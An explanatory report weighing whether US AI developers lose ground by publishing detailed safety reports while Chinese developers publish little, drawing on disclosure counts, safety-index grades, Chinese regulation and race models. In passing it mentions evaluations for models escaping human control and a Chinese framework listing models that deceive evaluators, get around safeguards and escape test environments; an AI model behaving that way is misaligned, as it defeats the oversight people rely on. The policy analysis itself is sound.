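# Safety disclosure by US AI developers when Chinese developers publish little

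## The two arguments and the terms they use

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Before a release, many of them test whether the new model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. The leading American developers usually publish a long report on the results, but most Chinese developers do not. Of 857 Chinese releases up to September 2026, only 31 had a published safety result that reviewers could match to a specific model, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

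The dispute is over whether US developers, and the United States, lose by publishing much more about the safety of their models than Chinese developers do. For example, a US company might release a model with several hundred pages on how many software flaws the model found in tests, how much it helped novices plan laboratory work, which filters stand between it and its users, and why the company judged it fit to release. A Chinese company might release a model of similar ability with a table of benchmark scores (results on standard tests of coding, mathematics and so on) and a link from which anyone can download the model. The Chinese company's engineers can read everything the US company published, while the US company's engineers get only the table and the model itself. They can take that model apart, which the US company lets nobody do with its own.

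A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its abilities, its risks, the tests the developer ran and the safeguards it applied. Most of the controversy concerns the card's dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can help cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks, weapons or escape from human control. These tests are still crude, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, warns that they cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. The developer normally also has a safety framework, a written policy on which test results trigger which safeguards or limits on release.

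The rival's model has open weights, which means anyone can download its trained parameters and run, test or alter the model. The download does not include guardrails, the filters and monitors that a provider runs around a model.

### What a system card contains

Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, describes system cards as public accounts of capability, risk, mitigation and deployment reasoning. For judging what a rival could learn, a slightly different division works better:

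- Capability levels are the results, such as the share of hacking exercises the model solved.
- Test methods are the way the developer got those results: the tasks, the tools the model had, and the prompting or extra training that drew out its best performance (researchers call this elicitation).
- Safeguards are the refusals trained into the model, the guardrails around it and the limits on who may use it.
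- Decision rules are the thresholds in the safety framework, together with the argument that this model falls below them or has enough protection to ship anyway.

A rival that learns of a capability level knows at least that something can be done, but not how. Test methods come closer to showing how. The Singapore Consensus identifies techniques for eliciting more dangerous capabilities as possibly too sensitive to share, and *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a proposal for cooperation among government AI safety institutes, treats detailed evaluation methods as a separate category from evaluation results. Details of safeguards mostly help people who want to get past them, who are more often criminals than competing laboratories. The danger also depends on the level of detail. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on openness,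 holds that firms can meet its standard for disclosing security practices with little or no loss of security. Published decision rules seem unlikely to help anyone develop AI faster.

A card normally leaves out the model's code, its weights and the details of its training data. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) identifies training data as the source of the risk that competitors could replicate a company's methods.

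American practice also varies more than the two releases suggest. The Transparency Index found that only four of the 13 companies it scored both tested for risks before release and reported the results at release: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Google DeepMind's safety framework mentions sharing test results with governments when a model reaches a critical capability level, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no commitment in it to publish evaluation reports for the models the company deploys. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* recounts that in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing any account of its safety tests, and that OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1.

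### What publication is for at home

The most familiar purpose of disclosure is outside scrutiny. In an example from Transformer, an independent analyst praised OpenAI for sharing its biological-risk tests of o1-preview, but concluded that the tests could not settle whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk. The analyst could make that criticism only because OpenAI had shared the tests. *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (Samadi, 2026) argues more generally that a card puts a company's reasoning into a form that outsiders can compare and question. Published safety plans allow similar scrutiny over a longer period because, as Lawfare has argued, readers can hold the developer to what it wrote.

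How much customers benefit from disclosure is disputed. In *AI Model Facts*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault argues that many of the disclosures legislators have proposed give users minimal benefit, and proposes replacing them with a short fact sheet (release date, supported languages, benchmark scores). The Transparency Index observes that companies readily publish capability scores because they sell the product, whereas reports of risk invite lawsuits.

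Regulators need evidence that a company measures and controls its risks. Some laws now require developers to publish that evidence, but regulators can also receive it in private. The Trump administration gives only the participating companies its framework for reviewing frontier models before release, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Anyone defending publication therefore has to show what it adds to a confidential report. The most likely benefit is criticism from people whom neither the company nor the government chose.

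Defenders, such as biosecurity specialists, software maintainers, and hospital and network administrators, need to know what attackers will soon be able to do. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that companies should disclose dangerous capabilities close to the time they notice them, to give the public longer to prepare. A company can brief some defenders privately, but only if it knows who they are.

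### The case against one-sided disclosure

Stated in full, the case has four premises.

1. System cards contain information that rivals lack.
2. Rivals can use that information to catch up.
3. Rivals publish nothing comparable in return.
4. The loss outweighs the public benefit of publication.

The argument's named advocates mostly discuss legal mandates, not voluntary cards, and each makes part of the argument. John Villasenor, a professor of law and engineering at UCLA, told a House subcommittee in May 2025 that overly broad reporting rules "would open the door to economic espionage" and that overly expansive transparency rules would undermine American leadership. Both are among his key points in *Safeguarding innovation and trade secrets in American AI leadership* (Villasenor 2025). Google made a related complaint to the White House two months earlier, in its filing on the federal AI Action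 Plan (2025). It urged the government to oppose mandates that let competitors duplicate products or give adversaries a "roadmap" for getting around protections. It also wrote that overly broad requirements bring "little public benefit", which is a short version of the fourth premise.

The general principle has wider support. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* urges the United States "not to make it easier for the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] to catch up". The essay is not about system cards, which Anthropic itself publishes, but an opponent of disclosure can fairly ask why the principle should not apply to them.

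The case is strongest when it does without any leaked recipe. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, an economist at Renmin University in Beijing, models a laboratory that warns the public of a dangerous capability. The warning contains no instructions and no performance figures. It reaches defenders, who protect themselves, and also a competitor, who may infer that the laboratory has pulled ahead and bring forward its own next investment. Ding points to a case between companies where a mere rumour had this effect: OpenAI reports that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing that someone else had made a breakthrough. A disclosed capability can also become a target by name. In June 2026 Jie Tang, cofounder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, promised that China would match Anthropic's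 Claude Mythos before the end of the year, as ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports. (Ding does not conclude that laboratories should keep quiet. In the model, a warning that a laboratory issues without any outside reward lowers the expected risk of an accident, even though it may spur the rival.)

Small effects could matter because the capability lag, the time a follower takes to reach a leading developer's level of ability, is short. In June 2026, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible gap in late November at up to nine months. By Sacks's estimate, a disclosure that saved a Chinese developer one month would cut the lead by between a ninth and a sixth.

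A finding that appears only in a card would be relevant to the first premise. The premise fails for that card if outside testers, or the rival's own staff using the product, had already measured the same thing.

The second premise needs evidence about timing. A rival's change of course after a publication, in the direction the publication suggested, supports the premise, but if the rival was already on that course, that is evidence against it. Ding also recommends comparing the rival's moves with the computing and release schedules it had beforehand, and not mistaking a purely defensive step, such as giving more security teams access to a model, for an acceleration.

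Counting what Chinese developers publish mostly tests the third premise. In December 2025 the evidence favoured it. American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed thirty companies and found that 60% of the American ones, and none of the Chinese ones, published detailed information on novel risks from their products. New Chinese model cards with real dangerous-capability results would count against the premise. Open weights would also count against it if American testers can learn from a downloaded model what a card would have told them.

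The fourth premise is the hardest to test because it compares months of lead with harms avoided, and the two have no common unit. Money is a minor factor, since Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety testing might add about a thousandth to the cost of a large training run. Evidence that defenders fixed a flaw, or that a company repaired a safeguard, because someone had read a card would weaken the premise, while evidence that a rival acted on a warning that nobody in the US acted on would support it.

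### The reply that rivals learn little

This reply depends on the idea of marginal information, which is what a rival learns from a disclosure beyond what it already knew or could easily find out. Its two premises are objections to the first two premises of the case.

5. Rivals already know most of what a system card contains, or can get it cheaply by other means.
6. The remainder does little to help them build a stronger model.

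Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, makes both arguments most bluntly in AI Futures' *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He argues that publishing a company's safety case (its argument that a system is safe enough) and its internal capability results would mostly give the Chinese government information that it will get anyway through spying and hacking, or that won't help it race faster. He cites the Manhattan Project as a precedent, writing that Stalin was better informed about it than Congress. Kokotajlo used to believe that announcing milestones would make rivals speed up, but he now expects them to race about as hard as they can regardless. He grants that some bad actors would learn some things sooner, but thinks the extra scrutiny is worth it.

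Others who hold this view are more cautious. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) claims only that a developer loses little or nothing by publishing what its competitors already know, which leaves open how much they already know. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* ranks evaluation results and high-level descriptions as much less informative than using the model directly. Direct use also allows distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs to copy some of its abilities. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the public gets summaries and trusted third parties get the sensitive details, which concedes that some details are worth protecting.

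The reply's reliance on espionage is a weakness, because the better American companies guard their secrets, the more a published page adds to what a rival can steal. Publication also adds more when a company describes a model without releasing it, because outsiders cannot query or distil the model and the card is one of the few sources left.

The fifth premise gains support whenever a rival or an outside tester reaches the same finding without the card. It loses support if a rival's own papers use a test or result that only the card contained. The sixth depends on what the rival did with such a finding. It would still hold if the rival copied a safety test into its own review process, but not if it used an elicitation method to train a better hacking model.

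### The reply that norms spread

The other reply is that disclosure is one-sided at present but doesn't have to stay that way. This argument appeals to norm diffusion, in which developers or states adopt a practice because others already follow it. It depends on three premises.

7. Chinese developers or regulators adopt disclosure practices partly because American developers follow them.
8. They would do so later, or less fully, if the Americans stopped.
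9. What they then publish is informative enough to matter.

The American Security Project holds a version of this view, calling voluntary reporting by industry critical to the development of global norms. Google does too. In the same filing where it attacks broad mandates, it suggests that the US government promote model cards (shorter documents similar to system cards) and technical reports in international forums. Perault expects competition to help spread disclosure to some extent, with other companies imitating Anthropic's published safety policy or trying to improve on it, much as search and social media firms adopted transparency reports. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, written when no leading Chinese company had published a safety framework, instead proposes persuading the Chinese government that such frameworks serve its own stated goals and that it already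 has the tools to require them.

Some AI safety institutions have already spread to China. In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025), it describes as its counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and others. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that DeepSeek has since issued a risk management policy.

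The order of publication alone is weak evidence for the seventh premise, since a Chinese developer might publish because the government told it to, because foreign customers asked, or because its own model alarmed it. Borrowed thresholds, shared test suites or explicit references to American frameworks would be better evidence. The eighth premise is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, and the closest thing to a test would be a period when American companies published less. If Chinese disclosure kept growing during that period, the American example was probably not the cause. The ninth can be checked by reading what Chinese developers publish. A document with test results, methods and a threshold that could stop a release would support it, but a statement of principles would not.

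## How much Chinese developers publish: the October 2026 count

The figure of 31 releases out of 857 comes from *Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier*, a study that SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, published on October 8, 2026. SemiAnalysis reviewed models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The nine were Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai.

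The firm defined a safety result broadly, counting any concrete finding about a named model, according to ПРАЙМ's *Reuters* (2026), a Russian summary of the Reuters story. The test could concern harmful output, toxicity, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities, or resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training). A general promise to develop AI responsibly did not count.

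| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| A safety result, timing unclear | 6 | 0.7% |
| Some disclosure, but no result for that model | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

(The six and the thirteen are what remains after subtracting the other figures from the totals, and the description of the thirteen is an inference.)

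Antipov (2026) reports in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, an article on a Russian security news site, that the late results came a median of 42 days after launch and that the slowest took 349 days. Many of these models have open weights, and a developer cannot take back a model once people have downloaded it, so a late result can't help anyone argue against the release. A delay of 349 days is also longer than the American lead, if David Sacks's estimate of six to nine months is right. By then the model is probably no longer the one that defenders most need to know about.

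Most of the published results did not concern the dangers that fill American system cards. Of the nine documents available at launch, only four covered the model's behavioural safety, and Antipov reports that just three documents included tests of cyberattack or biological capabilities. A figure near three is therefore more relevant to the dispute over one-sided disclosure than 31. Z.ai came closest to a full evaluation with GLM-5.3, whose August 2026 launch included scores on hacking benchmarks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). ПРАЙМ reports that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier model with public tests covering all three of cyber risk, biological risk and loss of control.

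### How good the measure is

The count makes Chinese developers look worse than they are because SemiAnalysis treated every size and dated snapshot of a model as a separate release. This produced an average of 95 releases per company, far more than the number of frontier models any of them has built. If a company releases a model in six sizes and publishes safety tests of the largest, the count records one disclosure in six, though a reader would probably say that the company had reported on its new model. American developers don't write a full report for every variant either, as GPT-4.1 showed.

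Starting the count in 2021 also lowers the percentage, because hardly any company in any country was publishing dangerous-capability tests then. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, offer a rough check on this effect because they only became common from late 2024. Antipov reports that 93% of them had no published results, so about 7% did, roughly twice the rate for all releases. Including older models therefore distorts the headline figure, but the share with published results is still low without them.

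The numerator, by contrast, overstates how much Chinese developers publish, because it counts a toxicity score the same as a careful study of whether the model can help someone build a weapon. Only the second resembles what American companies publish and what their critics worry about.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and its *Nature* paper on the model that September reported scores on benchmarks of harmful answers and tests of resistance to jailbreaks. These are concrete results about a named model, so by SemiAnalysis's definition R1 belongs among the late disclosures, with a delay of about 240 days, and not among the 813. But the results mostly measure whether the model refuses harmful requests. They give little evidence of how much it could help a user who had got past the refusals, which is easier to do with open weights because anyone can retrain the model to stop refusing.

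The count also excludes private testing. China Economic Review notes that the companies could have run tests without publishing them, so the count doesn't show that 95% of Chinese releases went out untested. This limitation doesn't affect the third premise of the case against disclosure, which is only about what rivals publish. An American company can't learn from a test that Alibaba keeps private, however good the test is.

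All of the releases in the count are Chinese. ПРАЙМ reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish dangerous-capability reports and the Chinese companies don't, but it gives no American percentage. The American Security Project's earlier review gave figures for both countries, but it counted companies rather than releases, so a company that publishes one good report and then skips the next three models still counts as publishing. An American percentage comparable to SemiAnalysis's would have to include every small model and snapshot from Google, Meta, xAI and other American developers. It would surely be well below 100%, though it is hard to believe it would be near 3.6%.

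### American and Chinese companies on one scale

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies from both countries against the same standards. It collects public documents and survey answers, and a panel of outside experts assigns letter grades in six areas. The two relevant here are risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability tests, their methods and the use of outside testers, and information sharing, which covers broader openness. The table gives the grades from Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, and from the following summer's edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

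| Company | Risk assessment, Dec. 2025 | Risk assessment, summer 2026 | Information sharing, Dec. 2025 | Information sharing, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | C+ | A- | B+ |
| OpenAI | B | C+ | B | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ | D- | D+ |
| xAI | D | D- | C | D |
| Z.ai | D+ | F | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | F | D+ | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | C- | D- |
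| Mistral (France) | not graded | F | not graded | D- |

The big gap in this table is between three companies and the rest. In December 2025 Meta had a lower grade for information sharing than any of the three Chinese companies, and by the following summer xAI was level with Z.ai and Alibaba. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index found something similar in December 2025. Google, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek were all missing from its short list of companies that tested and reported on time. xAI tied for last with 14 points out of 100, below both Chinese companies.

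The third premise, that American companies disclose and Chinese companies don't, is too simple. Anthropic, OpenAI and, somewhat less fully, Google DeepMind publish detailed risk assessments, which xAI can read as easily as DeepSeek can. If a system card gives away useful information, part of the benefit goes to American competitors that publish little in return. Someone concerned only with the national lead over China may not mind that. But for a company deciding whether its own card puts it at a disadvantage, helping an American competitor is the same problem as helping a Chinese one.

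The risk-assessment grades are a better guide to how much a company publishes than the information-sharing grades. The information-sharing grades partly reflect whether a company signed the European Union's code of practice for AI and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. Those are political positions, and rivals learn nothing technical from them. In risk assessment, the Chinese companies are clearly behind. The summer report describes the companies below Meta as offering little of substance to assess, with xAI a partial exception.

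One of the Future of Life Institute's risk-assessment indicators measures how openly each company shares its elicitation methods for dangerous-capability tests. The leading companies report, for example, that they tested "helpful-only" versions of their models, which they had not trained to refuse. Rewarding this openness makes sense for public scrutiny, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. But it also means a company can raise its grade by publishing more of what critics of disclosure most want it to withhold.

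Changes in grades between editions don't necessarily reflect changes in how much a company published. The three Chinese companies all fell to F in risk assessment within about seven months, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades fell too. The reviewers judge each company's current flagship model and choose their own weights for the indicators, and some of the reviewers changed between editions. The second edition also considered evidence only up to June 3, 2026, so Z.ai got no credit for what it published with GLM-5.3. The Institute concedes that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor safety practice because the grades rest mainly on public documents, and SemiAnalysis has the same problem.

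Even the best American reports have gaps. No company in the summer index had tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment comparing what people can do with and without the AI's help. Almost none had an independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of its model finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, so the testers could not have warned about that use in advance. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment, which had no data on whether its model could carry out AI research. American developers can also publish late, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

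So far, American developers have weakened their promises to pause development more than they have cut back on publication. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a dangerous threshold, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. Over the same period, those four companies and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks, as American and European legal deadlines approached. Competitive pressure evidently can change what a company promises, but it is less clear that it makes the company publish less, as one would expect if disclosure seriously harmed the company.

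### Why Chinese developers publish so little

Much of the reason Chinese developers publish little is that Chinese law requires them to file with the government rather than publish. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, a technical document from 2024, describes the tests. The provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, such as subversion, discrimination and infringement of people's rights. It puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it ought to refuse.

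This is real testing that companies cannot skip, but it is aimed at what a chatbot might say to the Chinese public. A model could pass comfortably and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. The results go to the regulator, which publishes lists of the services that have filed but not their scores. According to ПРАЙМ, SemiAnalysis concluded that Beijing's binding rules deal mainly with applications and their effects on users, and do not require frontier developers to run or publish risk assessments based on a model's capabilities.

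Chinese rules are stricter than American ones in some respects. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers commended China's binding requirements to label AI-generated content and report incidents, which gave Chinese companies a stronger baseline than Western ones on some indicators. But the same edition advised DeepSeek and Alibaba to start publishing system cards and basic model evaluations. A company can meet its legal duties in China while publishing almost nothing that a foreign reader could examine.

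State testing can produce the same result. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, tested 15 models and published anonymised findings, so readers could learn about the models as a group but not which developer had a problem. SemiAnalysis could not have counted these findings because its definition requires a named model. Without names, the findings lose most of their value to an American company judging a particular competitor or a hospital deciding whether to install a particular model. They are more useful to Chinese regulators, if they can learn the names.

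The Chinese government is now building more testing capacity. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led project to evaluate models for problems including data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). If its organizers publish scores for named models, Chinese disclosure as SemiAnalysis measures it could rise quickly, though the increase would result from government action rather than the example set by US developers.

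Chinese officials do take the more extreme risks seriously, at least on paper. Policymakers have been preparing for some of the same dangers that Anthropic's researchers warn about, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In September 2026 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Antipov lists some of the risks it mentions:

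- AI systems that recursively improve themselves
- models that deceive the systems evaluating them
- models that get around safeguards
- models that escape from an isolated test environment

Every item would be familiar to a reader of American safety frameworks. But the Chinese document sets no mandatory threshold for the most powerful models, so developers never have to add protection or delay a release because of a test result. It also doesn't require them to publish dangerous-capability tests. Meanwhile, the government is pushing hard for adoption. A state plan calls for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, which gives companies a strong reason to ship quickly.

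The law can't be the whole explanation, because companies under the same rules behave differently. Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for both editions, while DeepSeek and Alibaba answered neither. The institute noted in December 2025 that Z.ai had also allowed outside evaluators to publish their safety findings without censorship. Alibaba earned credit in the summer edition for being more open than its peers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour (acting against what their developers or users intended). Nothing in Chinese law seems to prevent the others from doing the same. Companies with this discretion can respond to foreign examples, among other things, which leaves some room for the argument that norms spread.

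Some Chinese developers would also say that releasing open weights is a form of disclosure. The Straits Times reports that they have promoted open weights partly on the grounds that cybersecurity teams can inspect and modify the models and use them for defence. This argument is partly right, because outsiders can run tests on a downloaded model that the developer never thought of or never wanted to publish. But somebody has to pay for those tests, and they can begin only once attackers have the model too. Outsiders also can't learn from the weights what the developer found before release, or why it decided to go ahead.

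The count ends on September 15, 2026, too early to show any effect of the new framework, which came out that month. It also misses several later developments at DeepSeek, including the company's risk management policy and a Chinese AI-safety group's tests of its latest model, reported in AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

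## What race models predict when one side discloses

Whether publishing more than a rival makes anyone less safe depends on what the rival does once it learns how far ahead or behind it is. Researchers have studied this with simple mathematical models of races in which a competitor can go faster by taking less care.

Most of these models are about how capable one competitor is compared with another. A system card can also reveal the methods the developer used to reach its level of capability. Information about relative capability can only change what a rival wants to do, but information about methods also changes what it is able to do.

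### A race to build the first AI

The simplest model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. The team then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

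A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, measures how much capability matters. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so when μ is large, doing so rarely makes up for a lack of capability.

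Armstrong and colleagues work out the Nash equilibrium under three conditions. In a Nash equilibrium, no team would gain by changing only its own choice. In the table, n is the number of teams, x is the winner's capability and Δ is the winner's lead over the runner-up.

| What the teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Chance of disaster, lower μ | Chance of disaster, higher μ |
|---|---|---|---|
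| Nobody's capability | μ / (en) | 1 − μ / (en) | 0 |
| Only their own | x / (en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ / ((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) | (en − e + 1)ⁿ / ((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everybody's | Δ / e | 1 − μ / (e(n + 1)) | 1 − μ / (e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

(The last column applies once μ passes en in the top row, en − e + 1 in the middle row and e in the bottom row.)

If the teams have no information, they all choose the same safety level, s. Cutting s by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en).

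If each team knows only its own capability, only the weak teams take risks, because the strong ones expect to win without taking any. A team that takes risks can therefore win only if all the others are weak too.

If every developer's capability is public, the leader's caution depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To win, the runner-up has to set its safety level more than Δ below the leader's level, s, so its AI would work with a probability of at most s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to the runner-up, where e is the share of the value it loses when the leader wins instead. The runner-up therefore doesn't compete if s is at most Δ/e, and the leader chooses that maximum. When its lead is small, the leader takes large risks however capable it is.

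These are the chances of disaster that the formulas give for two teams:

| Enmity e | Maximum capability μ | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everybody knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger grows the more the teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. Their formulas don't fully support this, as they acknowledge in the body of the paper. For example, with enmity at 0.5 and μ at 1, making capabilities public lowers the chance of disaster from 56% to 42%. The danger is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but that case has little bearing on system cards, because a developer that has tested its model knows a good deal about its own capability.

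### When a small lead doesn't guarantee a win

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. Two states race, and the one with the higher score wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)), where m is what they call decisiveness. With a lead of 0.2, that state wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong and colleagues' model.

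Public knowledge has two opposite effects. States that discover a wide gap compete less, because the one behind has little to gain from cutting corners, but states that discover a narrow gap cut safety drastically. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness (m). In Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulation, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. At m = 6, a lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time. When luck plays a larger part, two states that know they are level have less reason to gamble, because a little extra speed is less likely to decide the race.

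Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser can cause one too, both sides take less care, because each bears the whole burden of its own precautions and gets only part of the benefit. This version is closer to AI development, where a company that comes second still releases its model.

They offer Sputnik as an example of a narrow gap becoming public. Before October 1957, the United States underestimated Soviet progress on satellites, and President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority. After the launch, he made the delayed Vanguard project a top priority again, and the first American satellite was in orbit about four months later. In their contrasting case, South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race with its rivals. But they chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases can't test it.

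### An illustrative example

A small example with invented numbers reproduces both effects. A leader has finished its model and will spend four months on safety tests before launch. A follower plans the same four months of tests and knows that it is either 3 or 12 months behind, with equal probability. If it is 3 months behind and skips the tests, it launches a month before the leader and wins. If it is 12 months behind, it loses whether or not it tests. Winning is worth 10, and skipping the tests carries a penalty, which represents the accidents, fines or lost customers that the follower expects.

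Without any disclosure, skipping brings an expected gain of 5, which is half of 10.

| Cost of skipping | Follower doesn't know the gap | Follower learns it is 3 months | Follower learns it is 12 months | Chance that it skips, without and with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Tests | Skips | Tests | 0%, then 50% |
| 4 | Skips | Skips | Tests | 100%, then 50% |

Disclosure therefore adds risk when skipping tests costs 6 and removes it when skipping them costs 4. The break-even cost is the prize multiplied by the probability the follower assigned to a close race before disclosure. If the follower already thought a close race 80% likely, the break-even cost would be 8, and disclosure could only reduce risk at any cost below that. Above a cost of 10, the follower tests regardless of what it learns.

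This example assumes that the follower always learns the gap, as it would if a law required the leader to publish it. A leader that can choose may publish only when publishing helps it, but then the follower can also learn from its silence. If everyone knows that the leader publishes only when it is 12 months ahead, a follower that hears nothing can conclude that the gap is 3 months.

### Disclosure as a choice

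*Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek 2021) studies two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. A firm that has made its first breakthrough can prove it without giving away any technology, as a public rocket launch shows what a rocket can do without showing how to build one. The proof discourages a rival that hasn't made its own first breakthrough but encourages one that has. Firms therefore reveal their first breakthrough immediately only when research is slow and the rival is unlikely to catch up soon.

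Once one firm in the model has revealed its success, the other never reveals its own, because it now knows its position relative to its rival and has nothing to gain by disclosing. One-sided disclosure is thus a stable outcome in this model, which counts against the reply that publishing norms spread. However, the model has no customers, regulators or accidents, and a defender of that reply would expect the pressure to publish to come from them.

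Ding's model includes accidents and comes closest to the dispute over system cards. In its numerical example, a rival that knows the hazard is real loses 6 by accelerating and gains 10 only if the laboratory is ahead, so it accelerates only if it thinks the laboratory is at least 60% likely to be ahead. A dangerous finding alone would put that probability at 70%. But laboratories that are ahead lose more when a rival chases them, so they keep quiet more often. In one version, 18% of the advanced laboratories that have a dangerous finding publish a warning, compared with 28% of the others. A rival that understands this lowers its estimate to 60%, and it accelerates after 61% of warnings. The chance of an accident still falls by 0.024 percentage points, because defenders also act on the warnings.

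If the reward for publishing is large enough, whether in money, prestige or legal protection, the rival accelerates after every warning and the chance of an accident rises by 0.077 points. Compulsory publication also makes the rival accelerate after every warning, because advanced laboratories can no longer hide among those that publish nothing and the estimate stays at 70%.

Ding gets the best result by adding a confidential channel to defenders alongside public warnings. In the version with the smaller reward, the share of public warnings that set off an acceleration drops from 61% to 8%, and the reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold. The sizes of these effects depend on parameters Ding picked for illustration, but their direction supports the compromise of publishing summaries and withholding sensitive details.

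### Disclosure that also teaches methods

*Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) distinguishes what a disclosure signals to a rival from the knowledge it gives them. A leader that publishes a result signals that it is committed to the project, which may lead the follower to quit. But the follower can also use the result to close a share s of the gap between them. If the leader's result is worth 0.8, the follower's is worth 0.4 and s is one half, the follower's rises to 0.6.

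Gill finds that when competition is weak and development costs are moderate, the leader publishes fairly promising results. Unless s is very low, it keeps the best ones secret because they would help the follower too much. If AI companies behaved like this, their reports would leave out the results that rivals could learn the most from.

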